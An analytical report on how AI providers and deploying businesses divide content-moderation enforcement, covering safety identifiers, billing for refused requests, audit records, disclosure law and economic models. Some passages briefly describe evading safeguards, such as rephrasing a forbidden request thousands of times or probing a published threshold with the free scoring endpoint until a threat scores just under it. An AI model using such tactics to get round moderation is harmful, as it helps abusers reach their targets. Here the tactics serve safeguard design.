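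It can also make a deployer far too strict. Suppose the app earns 1 from each user and would lose 10,000 in a suspension. The app would then expect to make more money by banning anyone with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a suspension. Many of those people will be doing legitimate work, since OpenAI says its checks may occasionally flag security research and defence. Identifiers reduce this pressure as well, because a single user's suspension costs the app only 1. The app still can't ignore abuse, since OpenAI can withdraw an organisation's access after repeated violations.

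Developers may not know what could get them banned, even when OpenAI does. In the *New feature* thread, developers disagreed about whether unfiltered user content puts an account at risk. One believed that only the model's output could lead to a ban, and reported several million trouble-free runs of a tool that output a single digit. A deployer that doesn't know what OpenAI punishes may well spend its effort on the wrong safeguards.

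A group suspension punishes innocent users along with the offender. Collective punishment makes the most sense when the group can control the offender, and here only the deployer can. The other 9,999 users don't know who the offender is, and they didn't decide whether the app would send identifiers. OpenAI lets customers appeal before the seven days are up, but an end user would probably need the deployer to appeal for them.

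Identifiers reduce privacy because they let OpenAI connect everything a person asks in the app. Hashing an email address gives limited protection, because anyone who has the address and knows the method can compute the same code and look for a match, unless the deployer adds a secret value first. For people who haven't logged in, OpenAI's *How to incorporate a safety identifier* lets the deployer send a session code instead. This reveals less about them, but a blocked person may get a new code by starting a new session.

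OpenAI hasn't published how many deployers send identifiers or how often it suspends whole organisations. The incentive probably works in the direction OpenAI intends, but no one has publicly measured its effect or counted the innocent users who lost access because of it.

### Charging for refused requests

As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything if they involve dangerous biology, help with competing AI models, or attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It doesn't charge for requests blocked at that stage over cybersecurity or general harms. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards, and that it applies where the company measures low volumes of false positives.

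If refusals were free, someone could send thousands of versions of a forbidden question and pay only for the one that worked. Charging for refusals prevents this, but the penalty is small because it is only the normal price of processing the request. It should deter someone running an automated attack far more than a person who tries five times. Refused requests also count towards the customer's rate limits, which may do more to slow an attack. Since the deployer pays the bill, the charge gives it a small reason to find users who keep triggering refusals.

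When Anthropic charges for refusals, customers pay for its false positives, so it loses a modest financial reason to reduce them. Limiting the charge to categories with few false positives is a sensible response, but customers have to trust Anthropic's measurements. A category can also have few false positives and still have a high error rate, for example if the classifier made only 20 refusals and 10 were wrong.

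Anthropic acknowledges that beneficial life-science work can trigger the biology category and that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the category for competing models. A laboratory in either field could therefore pay repeatedly for refusals of legitimate requests. The category for competing models is the hardest to justify as a safety measure, because it enforces Anthropic's commercial terms.

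The exemption for cybersecurity also doesn't cover answers that a classifier stops partway through. Anthropic charges for the request and the text already sent, whatever the category. If a security company's legitimate question about malware is cut off this way, the company pays for a partial answer it can't use. If it has turned on fallback, it also pays for the model that finishes the answer.

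## Can anyone check what was detected and what was done?

Suppose a student comes to harm, and the parents ask whether the homework app detected the danger and what the business did about it. They would need information from two companies to get a full answer. OpenAI knows which model produced the scores, but only the business knows its threshold and whether the counsellor opened the alert.

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which can include prompts, answers and classifier outputs, for up to 30 days. It keeps no such logs for its standalone moderation endpoint, so a business that uses that endpoint may have the only copy of the scores. Parents who ask six months later what was detected and what was done will probably depend on whatever the business saved.

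### A record that joins the two halves

Suppose a student types a murderous line from *Macbeth* into the homework app. The software suspends the account, a member of staff upholds the suspension, and the student appeals. Here is an invented record of the case:

| Field | Example | Who has it | What nobody can tell without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request ID | req_81c4 | Both companies | Which score led to which action |
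| Classifier version | omni-moderation-2024-09-26 | OpenAI, and the business if it saved the result | Whether a new classifier explains why the same line got through last month |
| Scores | Violence 0.62 | OpenAI, and the business if it saved the result | Whether the classifier detected anything |
| Policy version | Conduct rules, version 7 | Business | Whether the rules in force that day prohibited the message |
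| Threshold | 0.50 | Business | Whether the software followed the business's own rule |
| Action | Suspension | Business | Whether anyone responded, and how severely |
| Reviewer | Staff member 4 | Business | Whether a person checked the case, and who can explain the decision |
| Time | Score and suspension at 19:02, review at 08:40 the next day | Each company has its own times | Whether the response came soon enough |
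| Appeal result | Reversal after four days | Business | Whether the business later accepted that it had made a mistake |

An investigator who has the score and the threshold can see that the software did what the business told it to. If the score had been 0.12, the suspension would point to a programming error. Without those two fields, the business could blame OpenAI's classifier and nobody could check whether that was true.

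The request ID matters most, because without it the two companies could be unable to match their logs, even if both sets were complete. Recorded times also matter. At Kenwood High School, they showed that staff had cancelled the gun alert more than ten minutes before the principal reported it.

It is easy to lose track of which classifier version produced a result. OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns an ID and a model name with each result, but the model behind the name `omni-moderation-latest` can change. OpenAI's *Moderations* also lists a dated version, which is better for a record because it avoids some of the confusion that Perspective's unannounced retraining caused.

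### What OpenAI's notices leave out

OpenAI suggests that deployers use moderation scores in audit trails, but its own safety notices contain only part of the joined record.

OpenAI's misalignment alerts are more complete than its other kind because they include request and response IDs. They also have a field for a reason, but it describes only the category of concern, and OpenAI says it can be empty, including for customers with zero data retention. OpenAI also warns that its alerts "do not provide a complete audit history". If a deployer gets an error when fetching an alert, the record may be missing, incomplete or inaccessible to that deployer.

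OpenAI sends a different notice when it warns or deactivates one of a deployer's users. OpenAI's *Safety* says this notice contains a case ID, a time, an identifier, the type of notice and a reason, which can again be empty. The homework business would learn which student OpenAI had deactivated, but because the notice has no request ID, it might have to search everything that student had sent to guess why. Neither kind of notice has a field for a threshold, a policy version or an appeal result.

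Under zero data retention, OpenAI has fewer records to inspect, although it still keeps images that may show child sexual abuse. Customers with this arrangement are responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies. If such a customer also keeps no log, a regulator investigating a conversation a month later may find no record of it at either company.

In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns of misuse across several interactions. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the content of those interactions stays in storage the customer controls or under encryption keys the customer holds. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the full alert and can investigate it.

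Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days when they use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. This gives customers less privacy than OpenAI's system does, but it leaves a second copy that someone could compare with the customer's account of what happened. Under OpenAI's system, the customer decides whether OpenAI's staff ever see the evidence, and only an innocent customer has a good reason to share it.

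### Decision traces

Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, propose a fuller record for deployers that run small language models on their own machines. Their system makes four decisions about a request:

- whether to accept it
- how to handle it
- whether there is enough evidence to base an answer on
- whether to release the answer

For each decision, the system writes a "Decision Trace" that records the request ID, the time, the rule or threshold it applied, the evidence it used and the outcome.

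The system records both what it blocks and what it allows. The sample log includes an entry for blocking a request for bomb-making instructions and another for answering "What is the capital of France?" Such records would fill a gap in the EU's database of moderation decisions, which has no entries for flags that led to no action.

A system can record a decision without carrying it out. In one experiment, the system kept deciding to reject requests and logging those decisions, but stopped enforcing them. The share of 200 harmful prompts that it intercepted fell from 81.5% to 54.0%. It probably still caught some because the model refused them or a later check blocked the answer. A deployer could likewise save every score without acting on the harm detected.

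Zhou and colleagues say the traces "do not establish accountability by themselves", and they didn't test whether human auditors could use them. Cobbe and colleagues' definition of accountability also requires that someone be able to impose consequences. The traces lack dedicated fields for a human reviewer or an appeal. The deployer runs the whole system, so the work doesn't show how to combine two companies' records.

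A deployer that keeps its own log can also edit it after something goes wrong. One partial remedy is to send a hash of each day's log to an outside party. If the deployer later changed an entry, the log would no longer match the hash, and the outside party could detect the change without having kept a copy of any student's messages. But a hash can't reveal an event that the deployer never logged.

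### What outside tests can show

Outsiders can learn a lot about a classifier without access to company records. In a black-box test, they send it inputs and study the outputs without seeing how it works. Hartmann and colleagues measured error rates and bias this way. Repeated tests on the same texts can show when a provider has changed its model. Tests can also show that a feature doesn't work as its name suggests, as when agentgateway's developers found that OpenAI's "block" mode didn't block.

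Testing the classifier does not show how deployers use it. Suppose two homework apps use the same classifier. One alerts a counsellor when the score passes 0.2, and the other discards every score. An audit of the classifier would produce the same results for both.

Testing the finished app can reveal a little more. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, so a tester could score 100 invented messages, send them to the app and see at what score blocking starts. This would give a rough estimate of the threshold if the app uses the same classifier, shows when it blocks a message and ignores the user's history.

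The tester wouldn't see whether a counsellor had been alerted or a reviewer had decided to do nothing. If the app answered a serious message as usual, the tester couldn't tell whether the classifier had missed it or the business had ignored the flag. PIRG's tests of the teddy bear had the same limitation. Invented messages about self-harm could also take the counsellor's time away from real students.

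### What the law requires companies to keep or publish

EU law has three relevant sets of rules, but none requires the whole joined record.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, so the record could be split between them. The most detailed requirements are for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Their logs must record when someone used the system, which database it searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. These duties, like the Act's other high-risk rules, don't apply yet and probably won't cover the homework app. The logs are also mainly for the companies and the authorities, not the public.

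The Digital Services Act gives the person affected more information. Under Article 17, a service that stores users' content must normally send them a statement of reasons when it removes a post or suspends an account for illegal content or a breach of its terms. The service must give the facts behind the decision, the law or term it relied on, whether software played a part, and the ways to challenge the decision. The harm-reduction forum would have to send these statements even if it were very small, but it wouldn't have to disclose the score, the threshold or the classifier version.

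Online platforms above a certain size must also send copies to the EU's public database. Earlier records there are inconsistent, which shows that a duty to publish doesn't guarantee usable information.

Article 40 lets approved researchers request unpublished data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, if they need it to study large-scale risks. Researchers could in principle ask for flags that led to no action, which neither the statements nor the database cover. But most businesses that build on an AI model are far too small for this rule to apply.

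### What AI companies disclose

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. Some of the drop may come from changes to the questions rather than greater secrecy, because 55 of them were new and the team made some of the others stricter.

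Companies disclosed much more about their rules than about what happens after release:

| Topic | Average score |
|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |
| Monitoring after release | 43% |
| Impact, including who uses the model | 29% |
| Usage data | 25% |

The score for acceptable use policies is a poor guide to how open a company is about enforcement. Two of its five questions cover who may use the model and for what, and all 13 companies passed both. The other three cover how the company enforces its policy, how often it does so, and how its policies vary by region. Anthropic passed all three, so it must have published some enforcement statistics, while OpenAI passed only one. The 2025 edition also dropped earlier questions about whether companies justify their enforcement decisions and allow appeals, so it can't be used to tell whether either has improved.

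The results on usage data show that some developers know little about what happens downstream. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, scored 80% and 100% on this topic. Yet both said they lacked important information from deployers about how much people use their models and what for, according to Wan and colleagues. A company can earn a point on the index by admitting it lacks some information and naming who has it, so a high score may partly reflect honesty about not knowing. The index also covers only developers, and there doesn't seem to be a similar one for the businesses that build on their models.

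Partnership on AI later reviewed 13 organisations for its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) and also found uneven progress in what they make public. It warned that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour private disclosure. Private disclosure could still help a regulator investigate a case, but it wouldn't help parents compare two homework apps.

### Challenging a decision

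A record is most useful to someone who wants to contest a mistake. But even the deployer may be unable to correct a mistaken block on a safety identifier, because OpenAI can't currently lift these blocks. The deployer could give a wrongly blocked student a new identifier, but OpenAI expects deployers to keep blocked users out, so this could look like helping the student evade a ban.

When someone contests a blocked request about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI asks for the exact message the person saw, the model, the time, a short description of the task and, if available, the request ID. Someone using another company's app is unlikely to have the request ID, so their appeal depends on the deployer's logs and willingness to help. A customer using Private Safety Processing may have to give up some privacy to appeal, since OpenAI's staff can't see the content unless the customer shares it.

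Some developers complain that they can't learn anything from a warning. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one describes using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build a feature for exporting account records from the developer's own platform. About a day later, OpenAI sent the developer a warning for cyber abuse. The developer appealed, but OpenAI upheld the warning without saying which request triggered it, which part of its policy applied or what to avoid in future. A later reply, apparently from OpenAI, promised to pass on the suggestion to make warnings clearer but gave no timeline.

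This is an anecdote from one side of a dispute, and the developer may have left out something important. It also concerns a tool that OpenAI runs itself. But the complaint is plausible, because OpenAI's notices to deployers about individual users also lack a request ID and may not give a reason.

### Privacy and the risk of helping abusers

The joined record would be sensitive even without the student's message. A list of students with high self-harm scores could do serious damage if it leaked, especially if many of the scores were wrong. Longer retention and wider access both increase this risk. One compromise is to keep the message separate from the rest of the record and delete it sooner. Once the message was deleted, an auditor could still check whether staff answered alerts on time, but not whether a particular alert was correct.

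Fuller disclosure can also help people evade detection. If the homework business published its threshold of 0.50, someone could keep rewriting a threat and checking it with OpenAI's free endpoint until it scored 0.49. Secrecy gives limited protection here, because a patient person could find the threshold by trial and error, though they might lose an account with each attempt. Secrecy is much easier to justify for dangerous biology, where OpenAI gives out no scores and a single success could be catastrophic.

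Telling someone which request led to a warning is usually less risky than publishing a threshold. Someone deliberately testing the limits can probably guess the request already, so the information mainly helps honest developers, who may have no idea. OpenAI could therefore identify the request and the relevant policy in most warnings, and withhold details only where they would help someone do serious harm.

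The public can judge how well a deployer responds from totals, without seeing individual records. The homework business could publish how many self-harm flags it received in a year, how many a person reviewed, how long the reviews took and how many decisions it reversed on appeal. Parents could then see whether anyone was reading the flags. If a business serves only one small school, even these totals might identify a student, so it would be safer to combine them with figures from other schools.

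## When does leaving enforcement to deployers improve safety, and when does it weaken it?

Leaving enforcement to deployers tends to make people safer when deployers need different rules, know things the provider doesn't, and suffer most of the damage from their own mistakes. It tends to make people less safe when the damage falls on strangers, or when someone can get from one deployer what another refused. Nobody seems to have directly compared enforcement by deployers with enforcement by providers, so the case for either rests on an older debate about social media, a few results from economics and some arithmetic.

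### The case for local decisions

Deployers need different thresholds. If a children's app and a harm-reduction forum share one, at least one of them will make serious mistakes. Careful people also disagree about individual posts. In the Bluesky test by Majumdar and colleagues, the two reviewers of disputed posts had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.27, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In many of these cases, one model called a post rude and the other called it safe. A provider that sets one rule for all deployers in such cases is mostly imposing a preference.

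Local people may also know more. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) asked Arab annotators to judge 448 Arabic posts from a collection that Facebook had removed during the Palestine-Israel conflict. The annotators thought most of the removals were wrong, even by Facebook's own rules. A collection of removed posts can't show how often Facebook makes mistakes overall, and the annotators often disagreed with each other in their personal opinions. But the result fits *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), in which several moderation staff complain that working at scale flattens the differences between communities.

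A provider's scores can even hide the cases that most need local judgment. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) found, using reader comments, that a model can be most confident about the posts on which people disagree most. A deployer that sends reviewers only the posts with mid-range scores could therefore miss satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language. Someone who knows the community is more likely to notice that these posts need review.

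The remaining argument is about power. Masnick (2019), in *Protocols, Not Platforms*, argues that no company can moderate hundreds of millions of posts a day well, since every decision upsets someone and moderators rarely have time to learn the context. He would move decisions to "the ends of the network", using email as his model. Gmail users who dislike Google's choices can switch to another service and still write to the same people because email services share open standards. Under his plan, anyone could publish a social media filter, and a user might take one from a civil liberties group and adjust it. A speaker whom most people found vile would lose most of his audience without any single company silencing him.

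Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford, and several colleagues similarly proposed that outside companies, which they called middleware, take over moderating political content on the largest platforms. Fukuyama told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that big companies have "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to decide what people see. In *The Future of Platform Power*, Fukuyama (2021) says he was happy when Twitter and Facebook removed Donald Trump but troubled that they had the power to do it. He asks readers to imagine Twitter under an owner with Rupert Murdoch's politics. He also cites reports that platforms had suppressed critics of India's prime minister, and points out that users rarely notice when a post disappears.

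Both arguments apply to AI providers. If a provider's classifier treats ordinary sentences about gay people as suspicious and the provider does the blocking, every product built on its models makes the same mistake. Each deployer can correct the mistake if the provider only sends scores. A provider can also use its safety systems to serve its own interests, as Anthropic arguably does when it uses classifiers to block requests for help with competing models.

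But Masnick and Fukuyama want to give the choice to the person reading, whereas with a moderation score a business makes it. The student using the homework app doesn't choose the threshold, and the school may have chosen the app. Deployer control has some value because it spreads power among more companies, but it gives end users a say only if they can easily switch.

### What the critics say

Several scholars replied to Fukuyama in the same journal, under the same title. Faris and Donovan (2021) supported giving users more control but thought he had defined the problem too narrowly. By Fukuyama's account, they accused him of playing down people who use harassment and threats to drive others out of public debate. Nathalie Maréchal worried that self-chosen filter bubbles would be just as bad, according to Tech Policy Press' *Scholars Reckon with Democracy and Social Media*.

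Fukuyama replied that free speech rules out trying to eliminate toxic content, and that the aim should be to stop large platforms from amplifying or silencing it. This answer is much weaker for AI, because a model that writes 500 abusive messages for a user does more than carry someone's speech, and most people wouldn't see a refusal as censorship.

Keller (2021), a lawyer who liked the middleware idea, objected on more practical grounds that small companies couldn't match Facebook's tens of thousands of moderators and the expensive software it had built. She recalled the Internet Content Rating Association, which in the early 2000s hoped that churches, charities and others would publish lists of sites to block or allow. The curators "never showed up" because the work was hard, thankless and unpaid. Small firms could share the cost by using a common database of assessments, but Keller feared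 that this would spread the big platforms' opinions along with the facts.

Inline moderation scores are a version of that common database. With them, the homework business doesn't have to build a classifier, but it still has to pay someone to read the alerts, and the scores reflect OpenAI's definition of harassment.

In a later report, *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware*, Hogg, DiResta and colleagues (2024) make the objection that matters most for safety, which is that hiding abuse from its target does little good if everyone else can still see it. Someone whose home address is circulating online isn't made safer by a filter that hides the posts only from them. They also say that illegal and violent material is far more likely to stay up on decentralised networks, where one server can't control what the others share.

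Masnick expected these objections. He thought the worst users would end up isolated, with less chance to recruit, and that the police would deal with clearly criminal groups much as they do now. Civil society groups could also build software to watch open networks for danger. That last point doesn't apply to AI chatbots, because outside groups can't watch private conversations.

Fukuyama, the most prominent advocate of local choice, eventually conceded that the big platforms should keep filtering pornography, graphic violence and incitement to crime, because this work is complex and costly. He ended up supporting something close to a provider minimum, with middleware adding only a light layer on top.

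### Two checks or one?

Local decisions also seem to protect against everyone making the same mistake. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate than anything it replaces. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own staff or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate left on its list.

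Suppose there is one excellent candidate among many poor ones. The algorithm ranks that candidate first 60% of the time and second 12% of the time. Each firm's staff ranks that candidate first 50% of the time, independently of the other firm. If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the excellent candidate 72% of the time. If both use their own staff, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. Yet each firm does better by switching to the algorithm whatever the other does, so both switch and end up slightly worse off.

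The loss in that example is small, and a later result suggests that such losses are limited. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that firms choosing selfishly in a more general version of the model always achieve at least half of the best possible total. The guarantee requires rankings to be more likely than not to order any two candidates correctly, which may not be true of a biased classifier.

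Unlike employers in hiring, deployers moderating content aren't competing for one candidate, but they still benefit from a second check that misses different cases from the first. Suppose the provider catches 80% of harmful content and the deployer's own check catches 60%. If their mistakes are independent, 8% gets past both (0.20 × 0.40). If the deployer has no check and relies on the provider's signal, at least 20% gets through, because no threshold or review process can respond to harm that produced no signal. If the deployer also ignores one flag in ten, 28% gets through.

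Assuming independence is probably too optimistic, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed among the wrong answers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 forecasting questions, though some of the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

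Neither study tested harm classifiers, whose scores for the same sentence can differ widely. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that models may agree simply because some questions are hard for everyone. That matters when judging whether the models are really alike, but not to a deployer, since coded threats that are too hard for both classifiers to recognise still get through.

Here is how much the answer depends on the second check:

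| What the deployer does | Harmful content that gets through |
|---|---|
| Runs its own check, with independent mistakes | 8% |
| Runs its own check, which catches only 30% of what the provider missed | 14% |
| Acts on every flag from the provider and checks nothing else | 20% |
| Acts on 90% of the provider's flags and checks nothing else | 28% |

A second check also produces more wrong blocks. If each side independently blocks 5% of harmless content, together they block nearly 10%. That error rate is reasonable for stopping weapons instructions but harder to justify on a forum where people discuss drugs. A deployer can get some of the benefit of a second check with fewer wrong blocks by letting users report problems, since a person who has received a threat probably won't make the same mistakes as a classifier.

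When the provider detects and deployers only decide, much of the monoculture therefore remains, because every deployer shares the provider's false negatives.

### Different needs and effects on outsiders

Economists have studied a similar question about whether a town or the national government should decide on a public service. Wallace Oates's decentralisation theorem, published in 1972, covers services that affect only the people in the town that provides them and cost the same whoever provides them. For such services, letting each town choose its own level is at least as good overall as imposing one level on all of them, and it is better if the towns want different levels.

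If we treat deployers as the towns and enforcement as the service, the theorem supports letting each deployer set its own threshold, as long as its decisions affect only its own users. When they affect outsiders, a deployer that considers only its own losses will enforce too little, as in the earlier example of harassing messages.

Most harms involve both different needs and effects on outsiders, or spillovers. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) describes a model by Besley and Coate that weighs the two. In that model, local choice is better when spillovers are weak, because the benefit of tailoring policy to local needs outweighs the harm of neglecting neighbours, but central choice is better once spillovers are strong. In the model in *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (2007), however, stronger spillovers can sometimes favour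 local choice, because towns that spend generously also benefit their neighbours. A deployer that reports a dangerous user to the police may likewise protect people who don't use its product.

Oates also suggested that when a local service benefits outsiders, the central government can preserve local choice by paying part of the cost of each extra unit, with a larger share when outsiders benefit more. OpenAI's free moderation endpoint does a little of this by making detection cheap, but the deployer still pays the full cost of reviewing alerts. The provider would come closer to Oates's proposal if it helped pay for reviewing alerts about threats to outsiders.

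Oates (2002) wrote in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* that the issue can't simply be centralisation versus decentralisation. Agrawal and colleagues describe a model in which the central government provides some services and local governments provide the rest. AI providers already divide harms between themselves and deployers in much this way.

The theorem has a weakness when applied to AI, because it assumes that the centre must treat everyone alike, which a provider doesn't have to do. The provider could give the children's app one threshold and the forum another if it knew enough about them. The case for deployer control therefore depends on whether the provider can find out what each deployer needs.

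### Handing over the decision or asking for the facts

In 2002 the economist Wouter Dessein analysed a similar choice inside organisations. A manager has the authority to decide, but a subordinate knows the facts and wants something slightly different. The manager can hand over the decision, or ask for the facts and then decide. If asked, the subordinate will slant the facts, so the manager can believe only a vague answer. Dessein found that handing over the decision is usually better unless the gap between what the two want is large compared with how much the manager doesn't know.

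Suppose the right threshold for a product is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The deployer knows the right threshold, but the provider doesn't. The deployer wants a threshold 0.1 higher than the right one because it cares less about outsiders. If the provider lets the deployer choose, the threshold will be 0.1 too high.

If the provider instead asks the deployer what the right threshold is, the deployer will exaggerate. It can credibly report only whether the right threshold is below or above 0.3, and the provider will then choose 0.15 or 0.65. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 0.18, so the provider would do better to let the deployer choose.

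Now suppose the deployer wants a threshold 0.3 too high. Nothing it says is credible, so the provider guesses 0.5, with a typical error of about 0.29. Letting the deployer choose would give an error of 0.3, so when the deployer's interests diverge this far from everyone else's, even an uninformed provider makes slightly better decisions.

The case for leaving enforcement to deployers is stronger for ordinary content, where the provider knows little about the context and most deployers want roughly what their users want. When a deployer gains from misuse or wouldn't suffer from it, there is a better case for the provider to enforce.

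The result depends on the provider being unable to check what deployers tell it. A provider can't easily verify that a forum's users are mature adults who understand the slang, but it can verify that a customer is a security company with a contract to test a bank. When the provider can check the relevant facts, it can make the enforcement decision itself and still take account of context. This ability is the best justification for the vetting programmes that Anthropic and OpenAI run for cybersecurity.

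Dessein's model also gives all the relevant knowledge to one side. In practice, the provider knows things that the deployer doesn't, such as whether the same trick has appeared in other products. A provider that leaves a decision to the deployer should therefore also share its evidence, and a bare score between 0 and 1 contains very little of it.

### When abusers can choose the deployer

The discussion so far assumes that each deployer has a fixed set of users, but someone who wants help with malware can try one app after another. Jack Hirshleifer described this kind of problem in 1983 using an imaginary island where each resident builds the sea wall along their own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so the island's protection is set by the smallest effort any resident makes. He contrasted this with a ring of missile batteries defending a city, where one good shot is enough,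 so protection is set by the largest effort.

Either the provider or the deployer can stop a single harmful request to a single app, so each is tempted to leave the job to the other. But if an abuser can choose among a thousand apps, the outcome depends on the one with the weakest enforcement, and a careful deployer can do its job perfectly and still prevent very little harm.

Suppose 95% of deployers enforce and stop all the abuse they receive, while 5% do nothing. If abusers are spread evenly, 95% of abuse fails. But if 60% of abusers move to the deployers that do nothing and the other 40% stay evenly spread, only 38% of abuse fails (0.40 × 0.95).

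Persuading more deployers to enforce barely helps. If 99% enforced and the same share of abusers moved to the rest, the share of abuse that fails would rise only from 38% to about 40%. Making it harder to move helps much more, because 76% of abuse would fail if only 20% of abusers moved. A provider minimum that catches 80% of the abuse at careless deployers would raise the share that fails from 38% to about 88%, since abusers who switch apps would still face the same provider's checks.

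Abusers can also evade the provider minimum by switching to another provider or to a model they run themselves. If they all did, the minimum would stop none of them. It is therefore most useful when the provider's models can do things that the alternatives can't.

The 60% figure is invented, and there doesn't seem to be a public measurement of how often abusers move between AI deployers. The closest evidence is about people who spread misinformation. A summary of *A short history of misinformation-at-scale and efforts to mitigate it* lists backup accounts and moving to other platforms among the ways they adapt. It also says that when Twitter labelled Trump's tweets, engagement with them fell on Twitter but rose elsewhere. Spammers similarly began relaying mail through other people's badly secured servers. But Masnick says that services for people expelled from Facebook and Twitter haven't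 grown much.

These examples probably understate the problem for the most dangerous uses of AI. A propagandist who moves to a small platform loses the audience, but someone who wants malware doesn't need one, so an obscure app with a capable model works as well for them as a famous one. They have to find a careless deployer, but they might manage that by signing up for a few dozen free trials.

### Four tests for five kinds of harm

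These arguments suggest four tests for deciding who should enforce. If harm spreads beyond the product, the deployer has too little reason to prevent it. If context changes the judgment, the provider will make more mistakes. If abusers can move, careful deployers can't protect people by themselves. If the damage can't be undone, an appeal or a suspension afterwards comes too late, so somebody has to act beforehand. Here are the tests applied to five kinds of harm:

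| Harm | Does it spread beyond the product? | Does context change the judgment? | Can abusers move? | Can the damage be undone? | Who should enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Often | Very much | Yes | Partly | Deployer, with the provider acting on threats and organised harassment |
| Self-harm | Mostly not | Very much | Rarely the main problem | Often not | Deployer, with a safe response from the provider by default |
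| Child sexual abuse material | Yes | Hardly at all for images, sometimes for text | Yes | No | Provider for what its models produce, deployer for what users upload |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Very much | Yes | Sometimes | Provider, with exceptions for approved customers |
| Biological weapons | Yes, perhaps worldwide | Rarely for the most dangerous requests | Yes | No | Provider, with very few exceptions |

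Biological weapons are the clearest case for keeping enforcement with the provider. False positives do affect legitimate researchers, but a refused request usually just delays their work, while a successful attack could kill many people. A deployer is unlikely to know anything about its users that would make detailed instructions for spreading a disease acceptable, unless they work in a suitable laboratory, which the provider can check.

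**Self-harm.** Blocking does little to prevent self-harm, even though the damage can be permanent, which seems to call for the provider to step in. If a student writes that they want to die and the app returns an error, the student is still in danger and has one fewer place to turn. Someone needs to contact the student, and only the homework business can do that.

The provider can still have its model answer kindly and mention a crisis line unless the deployer has arranged something better. This would help most in products where nobody reads alerts, such as a small shop's chatbot. But a provider could reasonably refuse to give detailed instructions for suicide in any product, because very few products need them.

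Context matters as much for cyberattacks as for hate speech, but there is a stronger case for giving the provider the decision on cyberattacks, because the victims are strangers and the relevant context is easier to verify. Although a provider can't check whether a joke is affectionate, it can check a company's identity and its authority to test a system.

The strongest objection to vetting is that it slows defenders more than attackers, who can lie or use a model without safeguards. Anthropic says ordinary security work can trigger its classifier, so vetting does disrupt legitimate work. Fast approval would reduce this disruption, as would passing doubtful requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. If freely available models could do everything the provider's model can, the block would mostly inconvenience honest people, and the provider should relax it.

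The victims of hate speech are often outsiders too, which on its own would favour central control in Besley and Coate's model. But a classifier that can't reliably distinguish abuse from a reply to abuse will silence some of the people it is meant to protect, and a provider's mistake affects every product at once. Deployers should therefore make most of these decisions.

The case for leaving enforcement to deployers is weaker when someone uses a model to send hundreds of messages to one person. The volume and the target matter most then, and context rarely excuses such behavior. If the sender has spread the work over several apps, the provider may also be the only one who can see the pattern. It makes sense for the provider to act on such patterns and leave single remarks to the deployer.

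Hogg and colleagues use child sexual abuse material as their example of a line that is straightforward to draw, since the material is illegal. A deployer could offer almost no context that would change how an image is judged. Text is harder, because an adult survivor describing their childhood to a support service may use words that a classifier associates with abuse. A provider should let such a service discuss the subject but still refuse to write sexual content about children. The deployer still has to deal with what users upload to its own site.

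The classifications in the table could change. If every provider enforced the same minimum, abusers couldn't escape it by switching providers, so deployers' own enforcement would achieve more. If deployers had to pay for harm to outsiders, they could be trusted with more decisions.

### A provider minimum with adjustable settings above it

Most of the recommendations above combine central and local control. The most common combination is a minimum that nobody can switch off, with settings above it that deployers choose. Hogg and colleagues give the example of Reddit, where the company sets ground rules for the whole site and volunteers add rules for their own forums. The moderators of a cat photo forum, for instance, can ban pictures of dogs. For middleware, the report proposes a similar mix of defaults, warnings, incentives and minimum standards.

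This design deals with abusers who switch apps, and it leaves the children's app and the forum free to differ on everything else. Its main risk is that the minimum grows. Every public scandal gives the provider a reason to add to it, and those who lose out, such as a startup working with sensitive material, have little influence.

Hogg and colleagues admit that "who decides" remains an open question. They suggest industry bodies for technical matters and some form of public deliberation for the most controversial ones. At present each AI provider decides for itself. It would be a modest improvement if providers published the full list of what deployers can't change, with a reason for each item, so that others could debate it.

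### Blocking by default with approved exceptions

Microsoft takes this approach to its four main harms, while Google's adjustable filters are off by default on recent Gemini models.

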